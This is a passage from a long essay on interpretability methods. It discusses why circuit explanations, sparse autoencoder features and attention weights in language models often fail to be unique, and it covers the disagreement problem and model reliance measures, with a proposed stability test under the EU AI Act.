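| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The edges found only for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation, because the circuits look specialised but do the same job. Even repeated searches within one frequency band found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the data used to find the others.

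The edges that at least three of the five conditions share account for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. They include most of the copying mechanism known from other work, in which some attention heads mark each token with the one before it so that other heads can find the earlier occurrence of the current token. So for this task, the different circuits seem to be descriptions of one mechanism, each with different supporting edges.

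A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the models, and the circuit analysis detected the difference. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement was consistent with the main result.

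Another of their tests is less persuasive. They copied the residual stream at the final position from a text in one band into a text in another, and in the four larger models the output followed the copied values at least 94% of the time. But if the answer has already reached the final position by then, the output will follow it whichever route it took. They also treated each edge as a connection between whole components, and did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

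The two studies of language models differ in whether they deliberately sought different circuits, an issue that also arose in the dispute over attention. Chen and colleagues found their most striking circuits with a search that penalizes overlap, much as Jain and Wallace searched for the most different weights. Makou and colleagues found different circuits without seeking them, and these overlap far more than Chen and colleagues' circuits do.

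How much the circuits overlap also depends on what they are required to reproduce. With another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% under the first requirement and 34.0% under the second. They suggest that the second requirement only makes the method look stable, because it keeps edges that have nothing to do with the task. But someone who wants to explain this model, rather than find any way of choosing the right name, has good reason to prefer the stricter requirement.

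### Mappings that make any algorithm fit

A further problem with the algorithm-first search is the mapping between network and algorithm. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which match each of the algorithm's variables to fixed directions in the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this limit, and under certain assumptions, a perfect mapping exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it.

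Suppose every input produces a different pattern of activations in a layer. A flexible enough mapping can recover the input from the pattern, compute any variable in the algorithm, and store the result as a separate number. When a researcher swaps that number, the mapping can convert the new value back into a pattern that makes the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. In that case the mapping, rather than the network, performs the computation that the explanation describes.

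The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that some pattern of activations in each layer leads to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable in practice, though not always strictly true.

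Their experiments went beyond the theorem by showing that the mappings also fitted networks that could not do the task. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the same kind of task as Chen and colleagues. The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible non-linear mapping, IIA reached 100% even for untrained models with random parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training. The fit of a linear mapping followed the model's performance much more closely.

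The choice of mapping can also change where in a network an algorithm seems to be. In a small network that had to compare two pairs of vectors, linear mappings found the intermediate comparisons in the early layers but much less clearly in the third, while non-linear mappings found them equally well in all three.

Researchers can reject bad mappings by testing them on new data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low, so the mapping had probably memorized facts about particular names. Researchers can also allow only linear mappings, but this helps only if the network stores the relevant information linearly, and there is growing evidence that some information is stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings for the name task because these track the model's learning,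 but they admit that they cannot justify this preference formally.

Limits on how complex the mapping can be prevent some algorithms from fitting, but more than one may still fit. Four formulas fit the XOR network even though each variable was mapped to a single neuron, which is about as simple as a mapping can be.

### Whether uniqueness is worth demanding

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough without being unique if it lets us predict or control what a network does. They mention a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues think that being clear about the goal resolves the dispute. It does if the only goals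 are prediction and control, but the dormant pathway still matters to someone who wants to know how the model normally works.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will help those who want a single one. It seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more neuron, and in their experiments, selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and in testing it against several criteria at once.

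They also consider that a unique explanation may be out of reach. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so no experiment can decide between them. Some of the XOR explanations are like this, such as the two formulas with swapped labels, and we lose nothing by accepting both. But the two candidates for the final gate make conflicting predictions about what happens when both neurons are forced to 0, so a researcher can decide between them by running that experiment.

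## When methods and analysts disagree about the same model

Two researchers can reach different explanations of the same network for either of two reasons. Both explanations may fit the evidence, however carefully the researchers work. Or the result may depend on settings they chose differently, such as the ablation method or the random seed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a small network to show how the evidence can be ambiguous. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is A OR B. In the usual test, we set every node outside a proposed circuit to 0 and check whether the output is still right for both inputs. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass. If all analysts use a program that tries single nodes in alphabetical order and stops at the first success, they will all report {A}, whatever their data or seed, even though the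 evidence does not favour A over B.

Analysts can also get different results because of sampling error, even when the question is unambiguous. Removing a particular node has one average effect over all the reviews in a collection. Two analysts who each estimate that effect from 20 reviews will probably get different numbers, and may disagree about which of two nodes matters more. Their estimates would converge if they used more reviews, whereas more data would never decide between A and B.

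Some settings change what an analysis measures. Suppose a component adds 5 to the score of every review. Replacing its output with zero lowers every score by 5, but replacing it with its average changes none. Both results are correct, and the analysts will keep disagreeing until they notice that they measured different things.

### Importance measures with opposite signs

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools such as SHAP and LIME. (LIME approximates a model near one prediction with a simple linear formula.) Of these, 22 usually applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against the refusal according to another. In a separate study with 24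 data scientists, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or showed that the participant did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

Two methods can give the same input opposite signs and both be correct. Suppose an input x adds 4x − x² to a score, and x is 3. The gradient is −2, so a slightly larger x would lower the score. But compared with x = 0, the input has raised the score by 3. The choice between the two methods depends on whether we want to know which small change would raise the score or how much x contributed to it.

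### Features that depend on the random seed

Analysts can get different results even with the same method and the same data. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_F d_F

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and z_i is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any point in a text. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope each feature responds to only one, such as adverbs of frequency. Some have hoped to list every feature a model uses.

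Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether there is one such list. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when the directions are identical. They counted a feature as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction d_i that rebuilds the activation.

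Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in no other dictionary. Some of these looked meaningful, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a model may represent a concept even if a single autoencoder has no feature for it.

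Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training loss, which has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change improves. This doesn't settle whether there is one best dictionary that training usually misses or many equally good ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that treats these two possibilities separately. Two training runs with different amounts of data converge on the same features if, among other conditions, training finds a best solution and all the best solutions have the same features. If the second condition fails, more data cannot make up for it.

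Good reconstruction is poor evidence that another run would find the same features. In experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million. Only 2% of its features closely matched those of the larger run, compared with 29% for an autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They report a consistency of about 0.80 between runs for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active. This is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because 0.80 is an average similarity, while 42% is a share of features. If half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would count as shared.

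Song and colleagues also adapt a uniqueness theorem. If every activation is an exact combination of k features, and no two combinations produce the same activation, then with suitable data the dictionary is unique apart from the order and scale of its features. For 16 features with three active at a time, the theorem's data set has 940,800 examples. In their simulation of this case, 50,000 were enough to recover the true features with a similarity of 0.97. But for a dictionary with thousands of features, the theorem's data set would be larger than any possible collection of text, and real autoencoders reconstruct activations only approximately.

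The features that vary between training runs may not matter much. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because they were active less often. The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, though they pointed in different directions within it. If this is right, there is often no fact about which unstable feature is the real one. But someone looking for a rare behaviour may need a feature that is seldom active, even if its average effect is small. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report how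 many features reappear when the random seed changes, alongside the reconstruction error.

### One task under 15,840 settings

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined how far circuits depend on an analyst's choices, again using the task of picking the right name from two, with GPT-2 small as the model. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance in a public, timestamped record and drafted an abstract for either outcome.

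A program, not a group of human analysts, varied seven choices: how to score edges, how to ablate, which corrupted prompts to use, how to measure a circuit's quality, how strict to make the threshold, how to word the prompts, and which random seed to use for selecting them. Every option came from published work. One of the seven edge-scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the remaining 7,561 each produced a claim.

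To get from a circuit to a claim, a second program recorded whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. If n_c of the N circuits lead to claim c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The probability that two randomly chosen settings lead to different claims was 73.2%. With nine possible claims, it could not have been much higher than 89%. The most common claim was "early layers, distributed", with 41.1% of the settings, followed by "late layers, sparse", with 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of the edges that appeared in either circuit.

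Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, as Mahale acknowledges. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and these two extremes were the most common sizes. About 18% of all pairs match a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one. Such a pair can share at most 0.1% of its combined edges, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one.

The two most common claims can both be true, although Mahale also holds that they contradict each other. The ten most important edges could be in the late layers while most of the thousands of supporting edges are in the early ones. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, which, judging from the counts, must be "early layers, distributed". The two claims contradict each other only if each analyst says where the behaviour is located without giving the size of the circuit.

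Comparing circuits of equal size is fairer and gives a flip rate of 0.2746, against 0.4230 for random circuits, so the methods do find something. This average combines the two largest sizes, where the claims never differed, with smaller ones, where between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. If circuits of all sizes are pooled, random circuits look more stable than discovered ones, with a rate of 0.6774. That is an artefact, because a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every component, so it always leads to the same claim.

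Makou and colleagues found that circuits for copying looked different but did the same job. To see whether this was true here, Mahale checked whether the circuits got the same examples right and wrong. Any two agreed on about 60% of the examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given their accuracy. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. But the smallest were only about 51% accurate, hardly better than guessing. The settings seem to have let in many circuits that cannot do the task by themselves, and two circuits that are only guessing will disagree about half the time. The most accurate circuits, at about 95%, agreed on 92% of the examples, though they rarely made the same mistakes.

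The study is a single-author preprint on one small model and one task. More than half of the settings dropped out, and unevenly, so one of the four quality measures accounts for 52% of the claims. The 73.2% therefore applies to this particular grid of settings and is not an estimate of how often two real analysts would disagree. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia 160M but has not yet run it.

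### A stability rule for the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It does not ask for circuits, but a provider might want to use them to describe how its system works. Mahale proposes to accept such evidence only if

π* ≥ 1 − α

Here π* is the share of settings that lead to the most common claim, and α is the share that the regulator allows to lead to a different one. Even with a generous α of 20%, at least 80% of the settings would have to lead to the same claim. In GPT-2, only 41.1% did. Mahale also tried a much vaguer claim, written for people affected by a decision, with only two possible versions. The more common version came from 72.9% of the settings, so this claim failed too.

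Under this rule, the provider lists all the settings that a competent analyst could defend, cites a source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims, so the regulator does not have to decide which setting is correct. But the rule tests only whether the settings lead to the same claim, which does not make the claim true. In the network with two copies of the input, {A} would get a perfect score if every setting broke ties alphabetically. A vague enough claim would also pass, and π* depends on how many variants of each setting the provider lists. The rule is therefore better at exposing unstable evidence than at certifying good evidence.

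The documentation duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives as the expected date for full roll-out. Article 86 of the Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and the new dates for high-risk systems do not by themselves determine when that right applies.

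### What to report when several explanations survive

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, not just the one the method returned. For the network with two copies, these are {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Preferring small circuits would not settle which one is right, because {A} and {B} are the same size and swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Forcing each copy to 1 would settle it. When A is forced to 1, the output is always 1, but if {B} were the right circuit, the output would still follow X. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} remains. A researcher who had reported only {A} would have had no reason to run these experiments.

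The drawback of listing every explanation is that there is no short answer. An engineer can do little with the 45,543 interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found for one XOR network. If a search finds twenty circuits in a language model, we can't tell from that how many it missed. The list also depends on which kinds of explanation we allow and which tests we run, so we have to state both.

Reporting only what the surviving explanations have in common gives a shorter and more cautious answer. But the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} have no node in common, even though A and B perform the whole computation. All three imply that at least one copy of the input reaches the output, which is much less specific than any of the circuits. Gerasimov and colleagues applied a similar idea to autoencoders. They pooled features from many runs and kept those most likely to reappear. After brief further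 training, the resulting dictionaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones, but this selection favours common features over rare ones.

If the evidence supports only a range of possibilities, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*) would ask whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range. Suppose either of two circuits could be the source of a bias in a hiring model. The company needs to know which circuit is responsible if it plans to remove one of them, but not if it plans to withdraw the model.

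A standards body could instead fix the method by convention. Results would then be comparable, which is useful for audits, but agreement between them would no longer be evidence that they are right. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same random seed. They suspect that this is why other researchers could match features between neighbouring layers. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a prior assumption can select a model even when the observations do not identify it.

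A convention would also have to cover many choices. Fixing the quality measure, the most influential setting, still left a flip rate of 59.4% in Mahale's data, and fixing any other single setting left it above 70%. Developers could also train a model to pass the published test, much as Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to show misleading attention. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree, but this changes the model, and methods that agree can still all be wrong. Conventions do less harm when they only specify the question, such as which baseline to use for Shapley values, as long as analysts state the choice.

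The remaining option is to judge explanations by what they let us predict and control. Paulo and Belrose take this view of autoencoders, treating the features as a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses. In the network with two copies, {A} correctly predicts the output for every input, but removing A will not switch the output off, because B still carries the input. Testing the interventions we care about can therefore expose a bad explanation. Under this standard, however, we give up the claim to have found the true mechanism, and we have no assurance about situations that nobody has tested.

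Successful predictions also need to be compared with a suitable baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number. *Dead Salmons* describes a related problem in BERT. Simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of IMDb reviews from the activations in every layer much better than guessing. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters. Someone who compared them only with guessing could have concluded that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

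## Whether a component the task does not need can explain

Wiegreffe and Pinter also compared learned attention with a baseline network that gives every token the same weight. Where the baseline did about as well, they held that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This objection would apply even if only one set of attention weights fitted each prediction.

### Networks with equal weights

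In the baseline network, every token in a text of T tokens has a weight of 1/T, and training adjusts the other parameters as usual. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such a network for each of six tasks. Four use the discharge summaries and film reviews from their other experiments. The other two are telling world news from business news in AG News and baseball from hockey in 20 Newsgroups.

| Dataset | F1 with learned attention | F1 with equal weights | Difference |
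|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter expected a large drop on any task for which attention is necessary, but there was hardly any on the last three tasks. They concluded that AG News and 20 Newsgroups are not useful for testing whether attention explains predictions, so they left both out of their later experiments. They kept SST as a borderline case.

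Wiegreffe and Pinter kept SST and dropped 20 Newsgroups, although the two differ by only 0.001 in how much they gain from attention. On 20 Newsgroups, the gain amounts to about three fewer mistakes on 334 test texts. On SST, a network trained only to imitate the ordinary one scored 0.816, lower than the score with equal weights, so the 0.009 gain from attention could easily be an accident of training. Wiegreffe and Pinter had a better reason for keeping SST, because its attention weights hardly changed with the random seed.

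They argue that if a network with attention does no better than a very simple baseline, it is not using the extra capacity that attention provides, so there is no point in consulting its attention weights for any kind of explanation.

### Attention weights as a guide for another network

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether one network's attention weights are useful to another. They built a simpler network that scores each word without access to the neighbouring words and averages the scores using weights supplied from outside. These weights stay fixed during training and testing.

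They gave the simple network equal weights, the attention weights of the ordinary recurrent network, or those of an adversary trained to imitate the recurrent network's predictions with different attention. For comparison, they also let the simple network learn its own weights. The table gives its F1 scores with each set of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
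| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network did better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the recurrent network's weights, it even did better than a recurrent network that used equal weights, though by only 0.002 on SST.

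The adversary's weights were much worse than equal weights on SST and IMDb, although the adversary classified those reviews about as well as the ordinary network. On Anemia, its weights were as good as the ordinary network's. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a handful of words reveal the diagnosis there and are hard for an adversary to avoid. They also point out that this adversary's attention stayed closer to the original, but a divergence of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere, is a small difference to explain such a different result.

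Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures "some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". This is a reasonable reading of the scores, but a faithful explanation has to be about one particular model. A list of positive and negative words compiled by a person would probably also guide the simple network well, but we would learn nothing from it about how the recurrent network works.

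Weights can also be faithful to one network but poor guides for another. In a recurrent network, the hidden state at "was" may contain information about "waste", so an adversary can attend to "was" and classify the review correctly. The adversary's weights may correctly show where it gets its information but be useless to a simple network that processes words one at a time, because that network gets only the word "was".

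Another problem is that the recurrent network processes the whole text before it computes its attention weights, so the weights could encode its prediction. Suppose it attended to a full stop in every positive review and to a comma in every negative one. The simple network could then learn to score full stops as positive and commas as negative, and would classify the reviews very well without using any word about the film. There is no sign that this happened, but the test could not have detected it.

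The results are therefore good evidence that the ordinary attention weights are not arbitrary, since the weights tend to be high on words that are informative by themselves. The results are much weaker evidence that the recurrent network relies on its attention to those words.

### Facts that make no difference

Wiegreffe and Pinter's slogan depends on a step from what a task needs to what explains a prediction. Written out in full, the argument is:

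1. If a network with equal weights can learn a task as well as a network with learned attention, the task does not need learned attention.
2. If the task does not need learned attention, then attention makes no difference to the predictions of a network that has it.
3. What makes no difference to a prediction does not explain it.
4. So on such a task, attention does not explain the network's predictions.

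Philosophers have given strong reasons for premise 3. Hempel thought we explain an event by showing that, given certain facts and laws, it was to be expected. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, collected arguments that meet this standard but explain nothing. One, from Henry Kyburg, is that a sample of table salt dissolved in water because someone had cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under a dissolving spell dissolves in water. Another is that John Jones avoided pregnancy because he regularly took his wife's birth control pills, and every man who does so avoids pregnancy.

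Both arguments are valid and their premises are true. What is wrong, according to Salmon, is that the spell and the pills are irrelevant, because the event is just as probable without them:

P(event | supposed explanation) = P(event)

Salmon adds that Jones's taking the pills may do a lot to explain why his wife became pregnant, presumably because she went without them. The same fact can therefore be irrelevant in one case and relevant in another. Similarly, an attention layer could contribute nothing in one network and be essential in another with the same design.

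Reporting the weights accurately is not enough to make a heatmap an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that, on most theories, a description can be true and well supported and still explain nothing. It gives the example of a bird guide, whose description of a species does not explain the bird's development or behaviour.

Unlike the spell, attention weights enter the calculation. But in Michael Strevens's theory, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Depth* describes it, a causal influence belongs in the explanation of an event only if it made a difference to whether the event occurred. In *Depth*, Strevens gives the example of collisions between gas molecules, which affect the molecules but make no difference to whether the gas obeys Boyle's law, which relates its pressure to its volume.

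Strevens finds the difference-makers by starting with an accurate causal model that guarantees the event, then removing whatever he can without losing that guarantee. In the invented review with "waste", "time" and "was", the verdict is negative whatever the attention weights are, so this procedure removes the weights from the explanation. Lewis would object that the weights are part of the verdict's causal history, so describing them provides some explanatory information. Even so, premise 3 seems right for anyone who consults a heatmap to find out why a network reached one verdict and not the other.

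But Salmon and Strevens both ask what made a difference to the event that actually happened, not whether something else could have done the same job. If a woman takes birth control pills but would otherwise have used another reliable contraceptive, the pills still prevented a pregnancy even though she didn't need them.

John Mackie's theory explains why. He holds that a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the effect, even if other sets would have been sufficient too. The pills are such a part, because without them the rest of what she actually did would not have prevented a pregnancy. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, argues that this account fully handles the standard cases in which one cause acts before another can. If he is right, we can accept that explanations must cite difference-makers without accepting that those difference-makers must be irreplaceable.

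### Needed for the task and relied on by the model

The remaining premise, premise 2, is false because the network with equal weights is a new network, and training adapted all its other parameters to work without learned attention. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A review has three tokens: "superb" and two filler words. The table gives each token's attention weight and score, with "superb" first.

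| Network | Weights | Scores | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with attention | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 5, −3, −3 | 4.2 | 0.985 |
| The same network with its weights set to be equal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5, −3, −3 | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| New network trained with equal weights | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 13.5, −0.45, −0.45 | 4.2 | 0.985 |

The network trained with attention gives the filler words misleading scores, but this does no harm as long as it gives those words little weight. If we make its weights equal, its prediction changes from positive to negative, so the network relies on its attention. The new network gets the right answer with equal weights because its scores are larger where the first network's weights are larger, and smaller where they are smaller. A score of T × α_t × s_t with a weight of 1/T contributes the same amount as a score of s_t with a weight of α_t. Whether a real network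 can learn the required scores depends on the task, and on AG News it apparently can. The comparison therefore shows that different scores can replace attention, but a network trained with attention may still rely on it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object to hand-inserted attention weights because training adjusts attention together with the other layers. For the same reason, the accuracy of a network trained without learned attention does not show what attention does in a network trained with it.

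Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, make this point about input variables. A common way to measure a variable's importance is to train one model with it and another without it, then compare their errors. They object that this compares two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the variable. They call the result algorithm reliance, because the two models share a training algorithm. Their own measure, model reliance, scrambles the variable's values while keeping a single trained model fixed.

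The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose half the reviews in a collection are negative, and every negative review contains both "waste" and "boring", while no positive review contains either. As before, let x_1 record "waste" and x_2 record "boring". Both features then equal the label, and exactly four rules based on them classify every review correctly. We can shuffle x_1 by giving each review the value from another review chosen at random, which will be wrong about half the time.

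| Rule for "negative" | Accuracy | Accuracy with x_1 shuffled | Accuracy after retraining without x_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| x_1 OR x_2 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| x_1 AND x_2 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| x_2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The task does not need x_1, because a model retrained without it is just as accurate. Yet if a model uses only x_1, shuffling x_1 reduces its accuracy to chance. If someone asks why this model called a review negative, "because it contains 'waste'" is a complete answer, and the fact that another model could have used "boring" is no reason to reject it.

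Shuffling creates reviews with only one of the two words, which never occur in the data. For this situation, Fisher and colleagues offer an alternative called conditional model reliance, which shuffles x_1 only among reviews with the same x_2. In this example that leaves every review unchanged, so none of the four rules has any conditional reliance on x_1. This is the right result if we want to know how much a model depends on information that only x_1 provides. But it does not distinguish the model that uses "waste" from the one that uses "boring", and the two would disagree about any new review that contains only one of the words.

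Real data can come close to this example. Leo Breiman (2001) used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to analyse records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables each. He measured each variable's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17 were the most important by this measure. A forest using only variable 12 and a forest using only variable 17 each had an error rate of 14.3%, and a forest using both did no better. The two variables were highly correlated, and Breiman calls them surrogates for each other.

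An earlier analysis of the same data went wrong for this reason. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron drew 500 random samples from the records and selected the important variables in each. None of the four variables a previous researcher had identified was selected in more than 60% of the samples, so Diaconis and Efron warned against taking those variables too seriously. Breiman replies that when a model includes one of the two surrogates, the other no longer appears important, so each is selected in fewer than half of the samples. At least one of the two appeared in seven of the ten samples for which Diaconis and Efron listed the selected variables. A variable can therefore seem dispensable when models are compared, even though it carries most of the information that some of them use.

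### Reliance across equally accurate models

Breiman argues that such cases are common. He calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. If we want to predict something using five out of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 possible combinations, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Each may suggest that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting values. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, and says that each gave a different picture.

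Fisher and colleagues turn this into a measurement. Let e_orig(f) be the average error of model f, and e_switch(f) its average error when the variable's value comes from another random example. Model reliance is

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

A value of 1 means that scrambling the variable makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the error. They then collect all the models in a class F that are nearly as accurate as a chosen reference model, allowing an extra error of ε:

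R(ε) = {f in F : e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(f_ref) + ε}

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in this set:

[min MR(f), max MR(f)] for f in R(ε)

If the lowest value is well above 1, every accurate model relies on the variable. If the highest value is close to 1, none does, and we can discard the variable with little loss of accuracy. The ratio is undefined for the four rules about "waste" and "boring" because their original error is zero, but Fisher and colleagues also allow reliance to be measured as the difference between the two errors. By that measure, reliance on x_1 ranges from 0 to 0.5.

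Wiegreffe and Pinter's baseline provides similar information about attention. It shows that an accurate network for AG News can work without relying on learned attention, so the range of reliance among accurate networks starts at zero. It does not show how high the range goes or where the ordinary network falls within it. Fisher and colleagues describe calculating this range for neural networks as an open problem, so we can't simply use their method to find the rest.

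In their main application, Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a secret formula to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. They trained models to predict its scores for violent reoffending, using data on 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida. A model retrained without race and sex had a slightly lower error, 0.94 times the original, so predicting the scores does not require these variables. Yet among models with nearly the same accuracy, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Some of these models ignore the two variables, while in others the error could rise by as much as 56% when we scramble them.

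An auditor could not conclude from the retrained model that COMPAS does not use race or sex. But if at least one of the accurate models relies on race, sex or variables that stand in for them as much as COMPAS does, then COMPAS's reliance lies within the range. Fisher and colleagues conclude that these factors play between no role and a modest one. For age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, the range was 1.77 to 3.61, so every accurate model relied on these.

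Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) raise the same issue for language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They call it explanatory multiplicity, and warn that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input. They work for Guide Labs, which built a language model meant to be interpretable from the start, and they present explanatory multiplicity as a reason to build models that way. In their design, every training run uses the same list of concepts and breaks each output down into contributions from those concepts.

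This makes explanations from different runs easier to compare, but the explanations can still differ. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, different runs still produce different parameters, so two models could rely on different concepts for the same prediction. Such a difference does not show that either explanation is arbitrary. The rule that uses "waste" and the rule that uses "boring" have different explanations because they are different rules, and each explanation is correct for its own model. The difference is a problem only if we wanted to use one model's explanation to learn about film reviews in general.

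Fisher and colleagues want their range to reflect the prediction problem itself rather than one analyst's choice of model. A doctor who wants to know which measurements carry information about hepatitis should therefore look at many models, while someone explaining why a particular model refused a loan should look at that model, regardless of the others.

### Weak tests of attention

A weaker version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's claim holds. AG News and 20 Newsgroups are weak tests of attention as an explanation, because a network can do well on them whatever its attention layer learns, so training does little to favour one set of attention weights over another. If the weights are arbitrary on such a task, we cannot infer that they would also be arbitrary on a task where the network needs them. Wiegreffe and Pinter use the baseline to reach a similar conclusion, that changing the weights on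 these datasets is not evidence against attention as explanation.

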